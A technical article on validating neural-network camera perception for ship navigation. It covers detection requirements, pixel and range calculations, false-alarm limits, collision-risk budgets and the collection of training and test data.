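# Validating Neural-Network Perception for Safety-Critical Navigation at Sea

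## What a ship's perception system does and what validating it means

A ship's perception system is the sensors and software that detect, classify, locate and track what is around the ship, such as other vessels, buoys, floating debris and people in the water. For decades, crews relied on radar and their own eyes. In roughly the past ten years, manufacturers have added cameras that send images to a neural network, a program that learns to recognise objects from labelled examples instead of following written rules. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that it works well enough to depend on in the waters and weather where the ship sails.

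Seafarers call the underlying job lookout. Rule 5 of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG) requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions. The lookout must provide "a full appraisal" of the ship's situation and of any danger that she will collide. Because the rule requires sight, an officer who watches only the radar does not meet it, and because it requires an appraisal, a list of objects is not enough.

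### One wooden boat, from sensor to alert

On a hazy afternoon, a ten-metre wooden fishing boat with no transponder or radar reflector lies ahead of a container ship. The ship's perception system processes sensor data in several stages, and it can lose the boat at any of them.

At three nautical miles (5.6 km), even when the boat is broadside on, it is only six or seven pixels wide in the image from a 4K camera with a 60-degree field of view. It is about two pixels wide in the image from a thermal camera with 640 pixels across 30 degrees. The hull might not return a radar echo that stands out from the waves.

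In detection, the network outputs a list of rectangles for each camera image, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every rectangle that scores below a threshold set by the developer, so a six-pixel boat that scores 0.2 in one image and 0.6 in the next may be discarded from only the first. Classification labels each rectangle as a vessel, buoy, debris or person. Most detectors do both in a single pass, but the errors have different effects. A boat mislabeled as a buoy still appears on the display, but software that treats buoys as stationary will predict its movement wrongly.

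Distance is harder to determine, because a single camera measures direction well but does not measure distance. The software has to infer it, commonly from how far below the horizontal the object's waterline lies. From a camera 30 metres above the sea, a boat two miles off lies about half a degree below the horizontal, and a boat three miles off about a third of a degree. An error of a tenth of a degree in the ship's measured pitch changes the estimated distance to the nearer boat by roughly half a mile. Where radar has an echo on the same bearing, the software can use the radar distance instead.

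A tracker links detections of the same object across successive pictures and works out the object's course and speed. Trackers usually wait for several detections within a short time before they open a track, which keeps wave crests off the display. This can also keep a small boat off the display if the network detects it in only one picture in four. Once a track exists, the software calculates the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance between the two vessels if neither changes course or speed, and the time left until they reach it. If both numbers are small, the software alerts the officer or, on a ship that steers itself, plans a manoeuvre.

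An encounter with a boat lasts from the moment the ship's sensors could first have picked it up until the ship has passed it. If the alert comes too late for anyone to act, the encounter counts as a miss, even if the system drew an accurate rectangle around the boat.

### What each sensor picks up and misses

Radar is the only sensor in this chain with a long-standing international standard for how far away it should detect small boats. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set it in a 2004 resolution, *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment*. A ship's radar should detect a ten-metre vessel without a reflector at 3.4 nautical miles in the X band (around 9 GHz, which gives a sharper picture) or 3.0 nautical miles in the S band (around 3 GHz, which copes better with rain). For a ship of more than 5,000 gross tonnage,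 the distance is 11 nautical miles. A vessel counts as detected if the radar indicates it in at least 8 of 10 scans.

Those ranges assume no echoes from waves or rain. IMO set no minimum range for rain or rough seas in its table and asked manufacturers to state the loss of performance in the user manual. According to a footnote, the target's material can lengthen or shorten the range, which matters for a wooden hull. British authorities looked into how small craft show on radar after the yacht Ouzo and her crew were lost in 2006. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 349 (M+F) Amendment 1 Navigation safety* (2022) warns owners that a small vessel is not guaranteed to show consistently on radar, even with a reflector.

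The Dutch trade magazine SWZ Maritime described a collision in fog between a cargo ship and a wooden fishing vessel. The cargo ship's officer, busy with paperwork, noticed the fishing vessel's radar echo at less than one mile. The two were closing at about 11 knots, so he had some five minutes to judge the risk and turn.

With AIS, the automatic identification system, each vessel with a transponder broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio to every ship in range. AIS does not show anything that is not transmitting, and crews can switch it off. After the cargo ship Edmy struck the fishing boat Tornado, the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found that the Tornado's skipper had switched off his AIS to hide his fishing grounds from competitors. According to The Maritime Executive's *Disabled AIS Contributes to Fishing Boat Collision off Norway*, the boat did appear on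 the Edmy's radar plotter.

Cameras need neither a transponder nor a strong radar echo, but weather and light limit them. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compared shipboard sensors by range, resolution and sources of interference. Applied to the wooden boat, their comparison comes out roughly like this:

| Sensor | What it provides | What degrades it | The wooden boat |
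|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and bearing, at long range | Wave echoes, rain, interference from other radars | Weak echo, easily lost among waves |
| AIS | Identity, position, course and speed | Silent or false transmitters, radio interference | Nothing |
| Visible-light camera | Detailed colour picture, at medium range | Haze, rain, snow, darkness, glare | Clear by day at close range; faint in haze |
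| Thermal camera | Picture of emitted heat, by day or night | Warm backgrounds, heavy rain | Warm engine or crew may stand out at night |

Manufacturers cite gaps in radar, charts and AIS as the reason for learned vision. In August 2026 the German navigation company Anschütz and the machine-vision firm SEA.AI announced that they would add SEA.AI's camera and thermal recognition to Anschütz's navigation suite. According to MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026), the companies argue that radar can miss small or low objects in clutter and at close range, that buoys drift from their charted positions, and that AIS covers only active transponders.

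A person with binoculars can cover the same gaps, but people tire of looking, which is the argument for using a machine. According to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported in July 2025 that serious collisions between merchant ships showed no sign of falling, and that humans are poor at monitoring and find other things to do when under-stimulated. These findings show that a lookout can fail, but not that a given network would catch what the lookout missed. A camera also loses most of its range in the same haze that obscures the officer's view.

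### Advice to an officer, or input to a ship that steers itself

The same network can either advise an officer or supply input to what IMO calls an autonomous navigation system, one that can navigate under specified conditions without human intervention. An advisory system marks objects on a screen and sounds alerts, and the officer decides what to do. If it misses the wooden boat, the officer may still see it, unless he has come to rely on the screen. An autonomous system uses the network's output directly to choose course and speed, so it cannot take the missed boat into account unless another sensor detects it.

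Orca AI sells advisory watchkeeping assistance, and its chief executive, Yarden Gross, says a human will always stay in the loop. Torsten Pedersen led the system's introduction at the containership company Seaspan, taking it from limited trials to 100 ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (September 2026).

HiNAS Control, from HD Hyundai's subsidiary Avikus, is harder to classify. Its maker calls it a navigation *support* system, yet it detects obstacles and can change heading and engine speed. In January 2026 the shipping line HMM ordered it for 40 vessels, and Avikus said that its agreements for large commercial ships had passed 100 units, according to The Maritime Executive's *HMM and HD Hyundai's Avikus Sign Landmark Deal for Autonomous Navigation* (2026). In April HD Hyundai (2026) put cumulative orders above 500 and announced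 an approval from the classification society DNV. The two totals evidently rest on different ways of counting. Both come from the vendor and count orders, not ships at sea with the system switched on. Some orders are for ships not yet built, such as the car carriers due for delivery from 2027 that are described in PortNews' *Hong Kong shipowner Cido picks autonomous navigation for 20 China-built car carriers*.

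Far fewer ships have official approval to navigate themselves in commercial service. According to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, Japan's Meguri 2040 programme, sponsored by the Nippon Foundation, had four by 25 March 2026, all monitored from shore centres and allowed to sail autonomously only under certain conditions. In *MASS Momentum*, Michael Kei (2026), vice-president for technology at the classification society ABS, says the industry's attention is moving away from fully unmanned ships and towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

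The same system can also switch between these two uses during a voyage. Kalevi Tervo of ABB, an engineering company that develops electronic lookouts, told MarineLink that such a lookout helps most when little is changing, in good weather on the open sea, and that the bridge could then be left unattended under certain conditions. A network that had been advising an officer would become the only lookout. Anyone validating it has to know which of these situations the evidence covers.

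### Who is involved

The Japanese roll-on/roll-off cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 shows which parties are usually involved. Her owner, the shipping company K Line, worked with Japan Radio and YDK Technologies on the navigation system, which takes data from retrofitted sensors. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports that ClassNK, a classification society, issued the certification for autonomous shipping on 27 January 2026, and that Japan's transport ministry, acting as flag administration, passed the ship at its statutory inspection on 9 February. The route has heavy fishing traffic, rough weather and fog, so wooden boats are an everyday concern there.

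Generally, the developer builds the network and holds the training data, the weights and most of the test results. The shipowner buys the system and has to run the ship safely with it. The flag administration, the government authority of the state where the ship is registered, approves the ship. Classification societies set technical rules and survey ships against them, often on a flag administration's behalf. These roles can overlap. According to HD Hyundai, Avikus and DNV spent more than three years together defining the safety requirements for HiNAS Control and the method of checking them, and DNV then did the checking. Such overlap is hard to avoid when no standard exists, but readers of the certificate should know about it. A project may also have several developers. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* describes how three manufacturers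 each built a collision-avoidance function for the ferry Olympia Dream Seto.

### Verification, validation and the limits of use

In May 2026 IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which is not mandatory but gives the industry a common vocabulary. It defines verification, in paragraph 4.43, as testing and evaluation to prove that a ship and its systems meet the technical requirements "at a particular stage of their development". Validation, in paragraph 4.42, must prove that they are "effective, dependable and safe during real world operations" and that they satisfy the technical requirements in normal, abnormal and adverse conditions.

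Suppose the requirement is that the network find 90% of small craft in a fixed collection of pictures. Running the network on those pictures and counting the craft it finds is verification. If the collection has no pictures of wooden boats at dusk, the network can pass and still fail on a route where such boats are common, and only validation would reveal that.

Two further definitions describe the conditions under which a result holds. The operational design domain (ODD), defined in paragraph 4.26, is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". It covers external conditions, such as geography and weather, and internal ones, such as a failed component. The operational envelope, defined in paragraph 4.27, describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship and includes the ODDs of its systems.

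If heavy rain pushes the thermal camera outside its ODD, the ship can stay inside her envelope as long as radar and an officer on the bridge compensate for the camera. The IMO calls this a degraded state. The ship has to enter a predefined fallback state only when she leaves the envelope.

### Precision, recall and overlap

Test reports commonly include a detector's recall and precision. Suppose a set of test pictures contains 100 boats, and the detector finds 90 of them but also reports 30 boats where there is only water. Recall is the share of real boats that it found, 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that were real boats, 90 out of 120, or 75%. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the detector reports more faint boats but also more wave crests. Low precision can be a safety problem on a ship's bridge, because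 officers who hear too many false alarms may mute the system.

To decide whether a detection is correct, testers compare the network's rectangle with one that a human annotator drew. They measure the match by intersection over union, which is the area the rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. Two rectangles 20 pixels wide and 10 high, offset sideways by 5 pixels, share 150 pixels out of 250, which gives 0.6. Many tests count a detection as correct at 0.5 or more.

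For the distant boat, whose rectangle is 6 by 3 pixels, an offset of 3 pixels leaves 9 pixels of overlap out of a combined 27, or 0.33. The test records a failure even though an officer following the alert would have looked in the right direction. Each such failure counts against the detector twice, as a missed boat and as a false report. If 5 of the 90 correct detections failed this way, recall would drop to 85% and precision to 71%.

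None of these measures accounts for time, and neither does mean average precision, the benchmark score that combines them into one number. Ten misses among the 100 boats could mean that ten different vessels were missed, or that one vessel was missed in ten scattered images out of 100 successive ones, which may do no harm.

### Why nobody can check the network line by line

In ordinary bridge software, an inspector can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. A requirement such as "sound the alarm if the closest approach is under one mile and less than twelve minutes away" takes a few lines of code, which the inspector can read and test with values just above and below each limit.

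A detector's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs matched the labels on the example pictures. Its program code is short and generic, with no lines that describe a wooden boat. There is also no specification to check the weights against, because nobody can write down, in pixel values, what a wooden boat looks like in every light and sea state. That is why developers train a network in the first place. A low sun or an unfamiliar hull can change the output in ways no one would have predicted from the weights. An inspector can still run the network on pictures and sea passages that were not used in training and count what it misses.

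## Setting the requirement: what must be detected, and how far away

The perception requirement states what a network must detect, how far away and in what conditions. An inspector needs it before counting the network's misses. Most of the numbers in it follow from the ship's speed, how quickly the ship turns, and how much room its master wants to leave around other vessels.

### Why "90% accuracy" is not a requirement

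A detector can meet a contract's requirement of 90% accuracy without ever reporting anything, if the test set has 900 images of empty sea and 100 with a boat. Requiring 90% recall would rule out that detector, but one that misses every small boat could still qualify if the test set has 900 merchant ships and 100 small boats and it finds all the ships. Neither measure includes distance, so detecting a boat at 300 metres, half a minute before impact, counts as much as detecting it at three miles.

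Researchers on automated driving face the same problem. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores a system by whether it detects the objects inside the car's safety distance, how long detection takes, and how bad a collision with each object would be. A ship's safety distance is miles long.

A requirement should be testable, and each number in it needs a justification. For example, it might read: by day, in visibility of more than five nautical miles and winds up to Beaufort 3, the system reports any vessel six metres or longer while it is still at least three nautical miles ahead, misses no more than a stated share of encounters, and raises no more than one false alert per watch.

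### From the turn back to the detection range

A ship making 18 knots covers 0.3 nautical miles a minute. If a six-metre boat lies stopped dead ahead and the master plans to turn 30 degrees to pass it 0.9 miles clear, the ship must be on her new heading 1.8 miles from the boat. That is twice the passing distance, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. Allowing one minute for the turn, and three minutes before it for the system to detect and confirm the boat and for the officer to decide, adds 1.2 miles. The total is 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres), or ten minutes at 18 knots.

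The detection range is *vt* + *d* / sin *θ*, where *v* is the ship's speed, *t* the time until she is on her new heading, *d* the passing distance and *θ* the angle of the turn. If the master accepts a passing distance of half a mile instead of 0.9, the range drops to 2.2 miles. If the boat is coming towards the ship at 8 knots, the two close at 26 knots and cover 4.3 miles in ten minutes. The three-mile figure therefore holds for one ship, one manoeuvre and one kind of encounter, and whoever sets the requirement should state all three with it.

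TNO (2021), a Dutch research organisation, reasoned similarly about radar for small vessels. It worked out that a small vessel must be able to check for a clear passage at 330 metres, and showed that this distance leaves the vessel enough time to react. It proposed a detection range of 1,200 metres and a radar beam 5.2 degrees wide, which is 30 metres across at 330 metres.

### How many pixels the boat fills

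Suppose the ship has a camera with a 60-degree horizontal view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide. Its focal length in pixels is half the picture width divided by the tangent of half the angle of view, or 960 / tan 30° ≈ 1,663. An object's width in the picture is the focal length times the object's real width, divided by its distance. The six-metre boat, seen side-on at 5,556 metres, is therefore 1,663 × 6 / 5,556 ≈ 1.8 pixels wide. Seen bow-on, it spans about 0.6 of a pixel if it is two metres wide.

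The boat reaches 10 pixels only when it is 998 metres away. At 18 knots, the ship covers that distance in 1 minute 48 seconds, less than the three minutes set aside for detecting the boat and deciding what to do.

Ten pixels is a working figure, and some networks can detect vessels with fewer. *Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements* (Jokela and Kauvo, 2023) describes a test for the research centre VTT in which cameras pointed out to sea from a Finnish pilot station. A network the researchers had trained on vessels found the 50,629-ton ferry MyStar 19 km away in a box of 7 by 11 pixels, with a confidence of 0.38. It found another ferry at 20 km in a box of 7 by 12 pixels, with a confidence of 0.67. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would have excluded the first detection.

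Small objects also carry less information. *WUTDet* (2026), a collection of 100,576 ship images, gives all 381,378 ships the same label, partly because the distant ones show too little detail for anyone to tell their type reliably. Marineforum reports that in night search trials at sea by the German maritime agency BSH and the country's sea rescue service, objects often filled so few pixels that the systems could not always tell a person from an interference signal. It may make sense to require detection at three miles and a class label only at closer range. Ideally, the developer replaces the ten-pixel rule with a curve that shows how this network's recall rises with the size of the object in the image.

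### Lens, sensors, speed or a narrower ODD

The ship's designers can close the gap in several ways. The table applies some of them to the six-metre boat, lying stopped and side-on.

| Camera and speed | Boat reaches 10 pixels at | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels, 60° view, 18 knots | 1.0 km | 1 min 48 s |
| Same camera, 10 knots | 1.0 km | 3 min 14 s |
| 3,840 pixels, 60° view, 18 knots | 2.0 km | 3 min 35 s |
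| 1,920 pixels, 12° view, 18 knots | 5.5 km | 9 min 52 s |
| 3,840 pixels, 30° view, 13 knots | 4.3 km | 10 min 43 s |

A narrower lens helps the most, but the camera then covers only a small part of the sea. Jokela and Kauvo set 120 degrees ahead as the minimum field of view, which would take ten of the 12-degree cameras. Each picture would be about 7 degrees high, so a 4-degree pitch would take the horizon out of view unless a stabilised mount held the camera level.

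A zoom camera that turns can replace the row of fixed ones, but it needs time to scan the whole area. Lehtovaara and Tervo (2021), in *Maritime Digitalization*, describe a trial of one by their employer, ABB. At full zoom the view was 2.3 degrees wide, and from a stationary vessel in clear weather the camera could still detect a small pleasure craft at 6.8 km. Covering 120 degrees at that zoom takes 53 positions. At two seconds per position, the camera takes nearly two minutes to return to the same one.

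Their article, which also ran in Maritime Reporter (2021), compares the cameras with a human lookout. For a boat 4.7 metres long and one metre high, it gives a detection distance of 3.8 km for the zoom camera, 1.7 km for a lookout looking straight at the boat, and 0.1 km for a lookout looking 30 degrees to one side. The human distance is calculated from the minimum eyesight for deck officers, which can just resolve two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. The camera distances for the three smallest boats all correspond to a hull about 12 or 13 pixels high, so they look calculated as well. The comparison comes from a vendor, but it shows that an officer without binoculars would not meet the three-mile requirement either. A system that only had to match the officer's eyes could report this boat at 1.7 km, three minutes before an 18-knot ship reached it, which is too late for the turn described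 above.

Adding radar seems the simplest way to tell the zoom camera where to point, since the radar standard already requires a ten-metre boat to show at about this distance in calm water. This fails when a boat's echo is lost among the waves, and those are the boats the camera is there to find. The thermal camera from the wooden-boat example adds little, because the six-metre boat is only 1.3 pixels wide in its image at three miles. Liu and colleagues argue for combining sensors particularly in restricted visibility, where poor images delay detection.

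Slowing down helps, but it is rarely enough by itself. With the original camera, the ship would have to slow to 3.2 knots to get ten minutes' warning. It makes more sense to combine a moderate speed reduction with a better camera, as in the last row of the table.

The remaining option is to lower the requirement by tightening the ODD. Jokela and Kauvo limited theirs to the open sea, winds up to Beaufort 3 and light above 400 lux, roughly the level at civil twilight, which rules out most nights and much ordinary weather. An owner could also rely on the camera only where there are no small boats. The original camera shows a 34-metre vessel ten pixels wide at three miles, so it would meet a requirement that covered only vessels of that size. Someone would then have to show that smaller craft stay away from the route, or an officer would have to look out for them. The system also has to recognise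 when it has left its ODD. Jokela and Kauvo require it to assess its own performance and warn the officer when, for example, glare from the water saturates the picture.

### The false-alarm budget

Lowering the threshold to catch faint boats also makes the system report more waves as hazards, so the requirement needs a limit on false alerts. At one frame a second, even one false alert per 1,000 frames produces 3.6 an hour, or about 86 a day. If the ship meets 20 real hazards that day and the system reports them all, about four out of five alerts are false. At 25 frames a second, the minimum rate that Jokela and Kauvo set for the video, the same error rate would produce 90 false alerts an hour.

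The limit on false alerts is best set by working back from what officers on the bridge will tolerate. If they will accept one false alert in a four-hour watch, the system may raise one in 14,400 frames at one frame a second, or one in 360,000 at 25 frames a second. The detector doesn't have to achieve that rate on single frames, because the tracker can wait for several detections before it alerts anyone. If each frame had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a false detection, requiring three in a row would reduce the chance to one in a billion. But glare and breaking waves last for more than one frame, so the real gain is much smaller, and anyone claiming it has to measure it on video. Waiting also delays alerts and can make the system miss faint boats.

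The detection range and the false-alarm limit therefore have to be met with the same threshold and tracker settings. Otherwise a vendor can use a low threshold to meet the detection range and a high one to meet the false-alarm limit. The false-alarm limit is easy to leave out. None of the 46 requirements in the VTT document limits false alarms, though they are detailed enough to cover the nitrogen in the camera housing.

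### Dividing the collision risk

Besides the range and the false-alarm limit, the requirement needs a limit on how many encounters the system may miss. That limit depends on how much collision risk the owner and the flag administration will tolerate, and on how much of that risk they assign to perception.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked out a way to make this connection for automated cars. Earlier safety cases, they found, might contain a target for crashes per million miles and a detector's score on test pictures with no argument joining the two. They call their linking argument the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts from the highest acceptable probability that a perception error causes a crash and treats this as a "risk budget". Each dangerous situation gets a share, and a residual share covers situations that nobody listed.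 Within one situation, the risk is a product of three numbers:

risk = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is the chance that the detector then fails in a way that could cause a crash, and the crash rate is the chance that such a failure causes one. The authors split the misperception rate further by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or poor light, until they reach single-frame failures, which a tester can count.

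In the worked case, a car at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and a detector processes laser-scanner data ten times a second. Calculation and simulation showed that losing about half a second of braking, or five frames, could cause a crash. The tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive missed frames, so the detector would have to miss at least 14 of a maximum of 55 frames to cause a crash. In tests it missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames. With that rate raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, the calculated chance of missing the car in 14 or more frames during one approach was about 1 in 87,000.

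Adding crowded scenes and assuming a stopped car every 500 metres gave a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. Because a frame lasts a tenth of a second, this allows one crash in about 125 hours of driving at the assumed speed. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and the case was an illustration, but a ship project that borrows the method should convert its bound into collisions per year before judging whether it is small.

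Nearly nine-tenths of that bound comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of the cars in them (4.5%). The test set had only 67 crowded frames, so the allowance for sampling error raised the rate to 11%. More test images would have lowered the bound without any change to the network.

The figure of 1 in 87,000 also assumes that missing a car in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next frame more likely. The authors doubt this for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. If the detector missed such a car either in every frame or in none, the chance of missing it completely would equal the single-frame miss rate, about 1 in 15. Wooden boats that look unlike anything in the training data would raise the same problem at sea.

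The calculation for a ship has to include the chance that the officer or the other vessel prevents a collision when the system misses a craft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner and the flag administration tolerate one collision with a small craft in 1,000 ship-years. They assign half of that to missed detections and the rest to bad decisions, steering failures and other causes. Each year the ship meets 200 small craft that it would hit if neither vessel acted. When the system misses one, an alert officer also fails to notice it one time in ten, and the boat fails to get clear one time in ten. The tolerable miss rate per encounter is then 0.0005 / (200 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.00025, or one in 4,000.

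| On the bridge | Officer misses the boat too | Boat fails to get clear | Tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert officer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4,000 encounters |
| Officer who relies on the screen | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 encounters |
| Nobody | Always | 1 in 10 | 1 in 40,000 encounters |

The same network might be good enough for the first bridge but miss boats ten times too often for the last, and demonstrating a miss rate of even one in 4,000 takes thousands of recorded encounters. The result depends mostly on the one-in-ten figures, which are guesses about people. Multiplying them also assumes that the failures are independent, but haze can hide the boat from both the camera and the officer, and the ship from the boat. If all three fail together, the tolerable miss rate in haze approaches one in 400,000.

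The owner also has to choose whether to limit the average risk or the risk in the worst condition. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in haze, where the system misses one boat in 50. Those misses add only 0.0002 to the overall rate, so the system could still meet the one-in-4,000 average. Under a limit on the worst condition, the owner would have to reject the system or exclude haze from the ODD. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) applies a worst-case limit to an autonomous vessel's route: its planner rejects any leg whose highest risk exceeds the limit, even if the leg's average risk is low. The paper cites a recent survey that found the choice of risk measure for autonomous systems still open. Yuzui and Itoh (2024), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis of Collisions of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, start from the ODD when estimating collision risk.

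Kupjetz, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Structural Durability and System Reliability in Germany, has proposed a framework for ships that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Visibility, sea state and sensor faults affect how the perception system performs, and its failures lead to hazards in four severity categories from MIL-STD-882E, a United States military safety standard. The probabilities for perception come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a neural network gave each label to each kind of object. An analyst can change the visibility, add a sensor or improve the neural network, and see how the share of situations in the catastrophic category changes.

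That makes it practical for comparing choices of lens, speed and ODD, and it lets an approving authority see which assumption most affects the result. Its input data are weaker than its structure. Kupjetz took the confusion matrix from a vision model trained on a public maritime dataset, and leaves data from sea trials and multi-sensor systems to future work. Like recall and precision, a confusion matrix does not account for time. The analyst also decides the worst credible consequence of each failure, so a mislabelled buoy could be rated as a nuisance or a grounding.

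### Radar's table of named targets

Ship radar has had agreed detection ranges for more than half a century. IMO's *Performance Standards for Navigational Radar Equipment* (1971) required a radar to show a ten-metre vessel at 3 nautical miles and a navigational buoy at 2. The 2004 standard added targets and increased the ranges. The table below shows three of its entries, with a last column calculated for a camera with 70 pixels per degree, the minimum that Jokela and Kauvo recommend.

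| Target | Height above the sea | X band | S band | Height in the picture at the X-band range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 m | 11 nm | 11 nm | 2.0 pixels |
| Typical navigation buoy | 3.5 m | 4.6 nm | 3.0 nm | 1.6 pixels |
| Ten-metre vessel, no reflector | 2 m | 3.4 nm | 3.0 nm | 1.3 pixels |

IMO specified calm water, an antenna 15 metres up and a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 for a radar detection. That probability is not the rate of alerts on the bridge. Manufacturers must state the loss of performance in rain of 4 and 16 mm an hour and in sea states 2 and 5.

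The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 62388 (IEC, 2013) sets out test methods and the results a radar must achieve to conform to the IMO resolution. It has separate test procedures for the range of first detection in minimal clutter and for detection among clutter. Learned vision has no equivalent of the IMO's requirements for what a radar must detect and how far away, or of the IEC's tests for whether it does.

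### Could learned vision have such a table?

Jokela and Kauvo made the most direct attempt. They copied IMO's X-band distances into requirements for cameras, with shorter distances in directions away from the bow, and concluded that current cameras and detectors could meet them in good conditions. They describe detecting two large ferries but give no result for the ten-metre vessel at 3.4 miles, whose hull would be little more than one pixel high at their minimum resolution.

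They also translated IMO's condition that a target show in 8 of 10 radar scans into detection in 80% of video frames. The two are not equivalent, because an antenna that turns 24 times a minute takes 25 seconds to make ten scans, while a camera at 25 frames a second takes ten nearly identical frames in less than half a second. A network could score 80% by missing a boat for the first two minutes of a ten-minute approach and detecting it in every frame after that, but by the first detection the ship would have lost 0.6 of its three miles.

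IMO has had a numerical detection standard for cameras since 2000. It requires night-vision equipment on high-speed craft to detect a black metal target, with 1.5 by 0.5 metres showing above the water, at 600 metres or more with a probability of at least 90% under starlight. A crew member views the picture from that equipment. If a neural network analyses the picture instead, detecting the metal target is no longer enough to show that other objects of the same size would be detected.

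A radar echo depends on the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, and IMO assigns the ten-metre boat 2.5 square metres in the X band. Any test object with the same cross-section and height will give much the same echo. A neural network's response depends on colour, shape, light, background and the images it was trained on, and no single number can represent all of these. The network might detect an orange test boat every time and miss a grey one of the same size. A developer who knew the test object could also train the network on it.

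An entry for learned vision would therefore have to specify a population of boats, rather than the single target in the radar table. The population might be open boats of five to seven metres, in many colours and at many angles, in stated light, visibility and sea state. The entry would also give the distance by which the system must report them, the share of encounters in which it must do so, and the false alerts allowed at the same settings. The test would use boats or recordings that the developer had not seen. This would cost more than towing out a reflector, but all of it is technically possible.

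Regulators are some way from setting this requirement. Schmid, Portier and Herrmann (2024), in *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, surveyed 26 camera products for BSH and found learned object detection in 15 of them, but no independent comparisons of the products on sale. They note that ISO 16273, the test standard for night-vision equipment, does not specify machine-learning features, and they call for agreed performance measures and maritime test data. BSH expects IMO to discuss later which mean average precision or overlap threshold is acceptable, though neither would give an officer a detection distance. A new edition of ISO 16273 could include a table of required detection distances. However, the committee draft, ISO's *Ships and marine technology*, still covers only night-vision equipment on high-speed craft, so a table for daylight cameras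 on merchant ships would need a wider scope or a separate standard.

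## Collecting training and test data from navigation scenarios

Data collection starts once the requirement names the boats, conditions and distances to be recorded. The developer needs training data, and the assessor needs test data to count the network's misses. The steps are to list the scenarios, record them, label the data, split it into training and test sets, check its coverage and document everything. Errors in listing or recording the scenarios are the most expensive because correcting them means going back to sea.

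### Listing the scenarios

A scenario is a written description of one kind of encounter. For example, the container ship might approach a ten-metre wooden boat at 18 knots at dusk, in three-mile visibility and one-metre waves, with the boat stopped ahead and carrying no transponder. Most scenarios come from accident reports, weather records and masters who know the route. AIS traffic data help with merchant ships but leave out many small craft, so the planner also has to ask at fishing harbours and go through radar logs.

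*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Complete data include every condition in which the system will work, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data do not come almost entirely from one group. It cites a model for predicting kidney failure whose training records came 93.6% from men. Ship images taken almost entirely by day are unbalanced in the same way.

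Data are relevant if they resemble what the system will encounter, and for a camera that depends heavily on its height. From 30 metres up on the container ship, the waterline of a boat 500 metres away lies 3.4 degrees below the horizon, which is 100 pixels in the 1,920-pixel camera with a 60-degree view. From two metres up on a small uncrewed boat, it lies 7 pixels below. The container ship's network therefore has to detect boats against water, while the uncrewed boat's network mostly has to detect them against the horizon, so images from one vessel are poor evidence of how a network will perform on the other.

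### Recording in service and staging encounters

Ships in service are the obvious source of realistic images. *WUTDet* recorded video for three months from a 35-metre supply vessel in the waters around Zhoushan, China. It discarded video without ships, kept one frame every one to five seconds from the rest, and then removed frames that were badly blurred or looked too much like others.

Leaving out images of empty sea and blurred frames makes sense for training, but it would spoil a test. Testers need images of empty sea to count false alerts, and the system will encounter blurred frames in service.

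If a recorder saves video only when the network reports something, the boats the network misses never enter the recordings, and its recall measured on those recordings looks excellent. At 10 megabits a second, one camera fills about 108 gigabytes a day, or 39 terabytes a year, so saving everything is affordable. An owner who cannot keep that much can save randomly chosen hours, or record when triggered by a radar echo, an AIS message or a button the officer presses.

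In a staged encounter, a crew puts a known object in front of the camera. Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025), in *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, staged encounters on a river near Strasbourg. In one day they released bottles, plastic bags, polystyrene and wood upstream of two cameras, sent kayaks past as non-debris objects, and recovered everything they had released. The resulting dataset has 6,013 labelled images, none taken in rain.

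At sea, a hired six-metre boat can also serve as the target, with a GPS logger to give its distance in every frame. But fifty passes still show only one hull, and the crew will stay in harbour for safety on the days when the test would be hardest.

### What the public datasets contain

Many developers start with public datasets because they are free. *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (Prasad, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the oldest, the Singapore Maritime Dataset. It has 32 videos filmed from shore and 4 from a moving vessel. The shipboard videos total 1,196 frames, or about 40 seconds at 30 frames a second.

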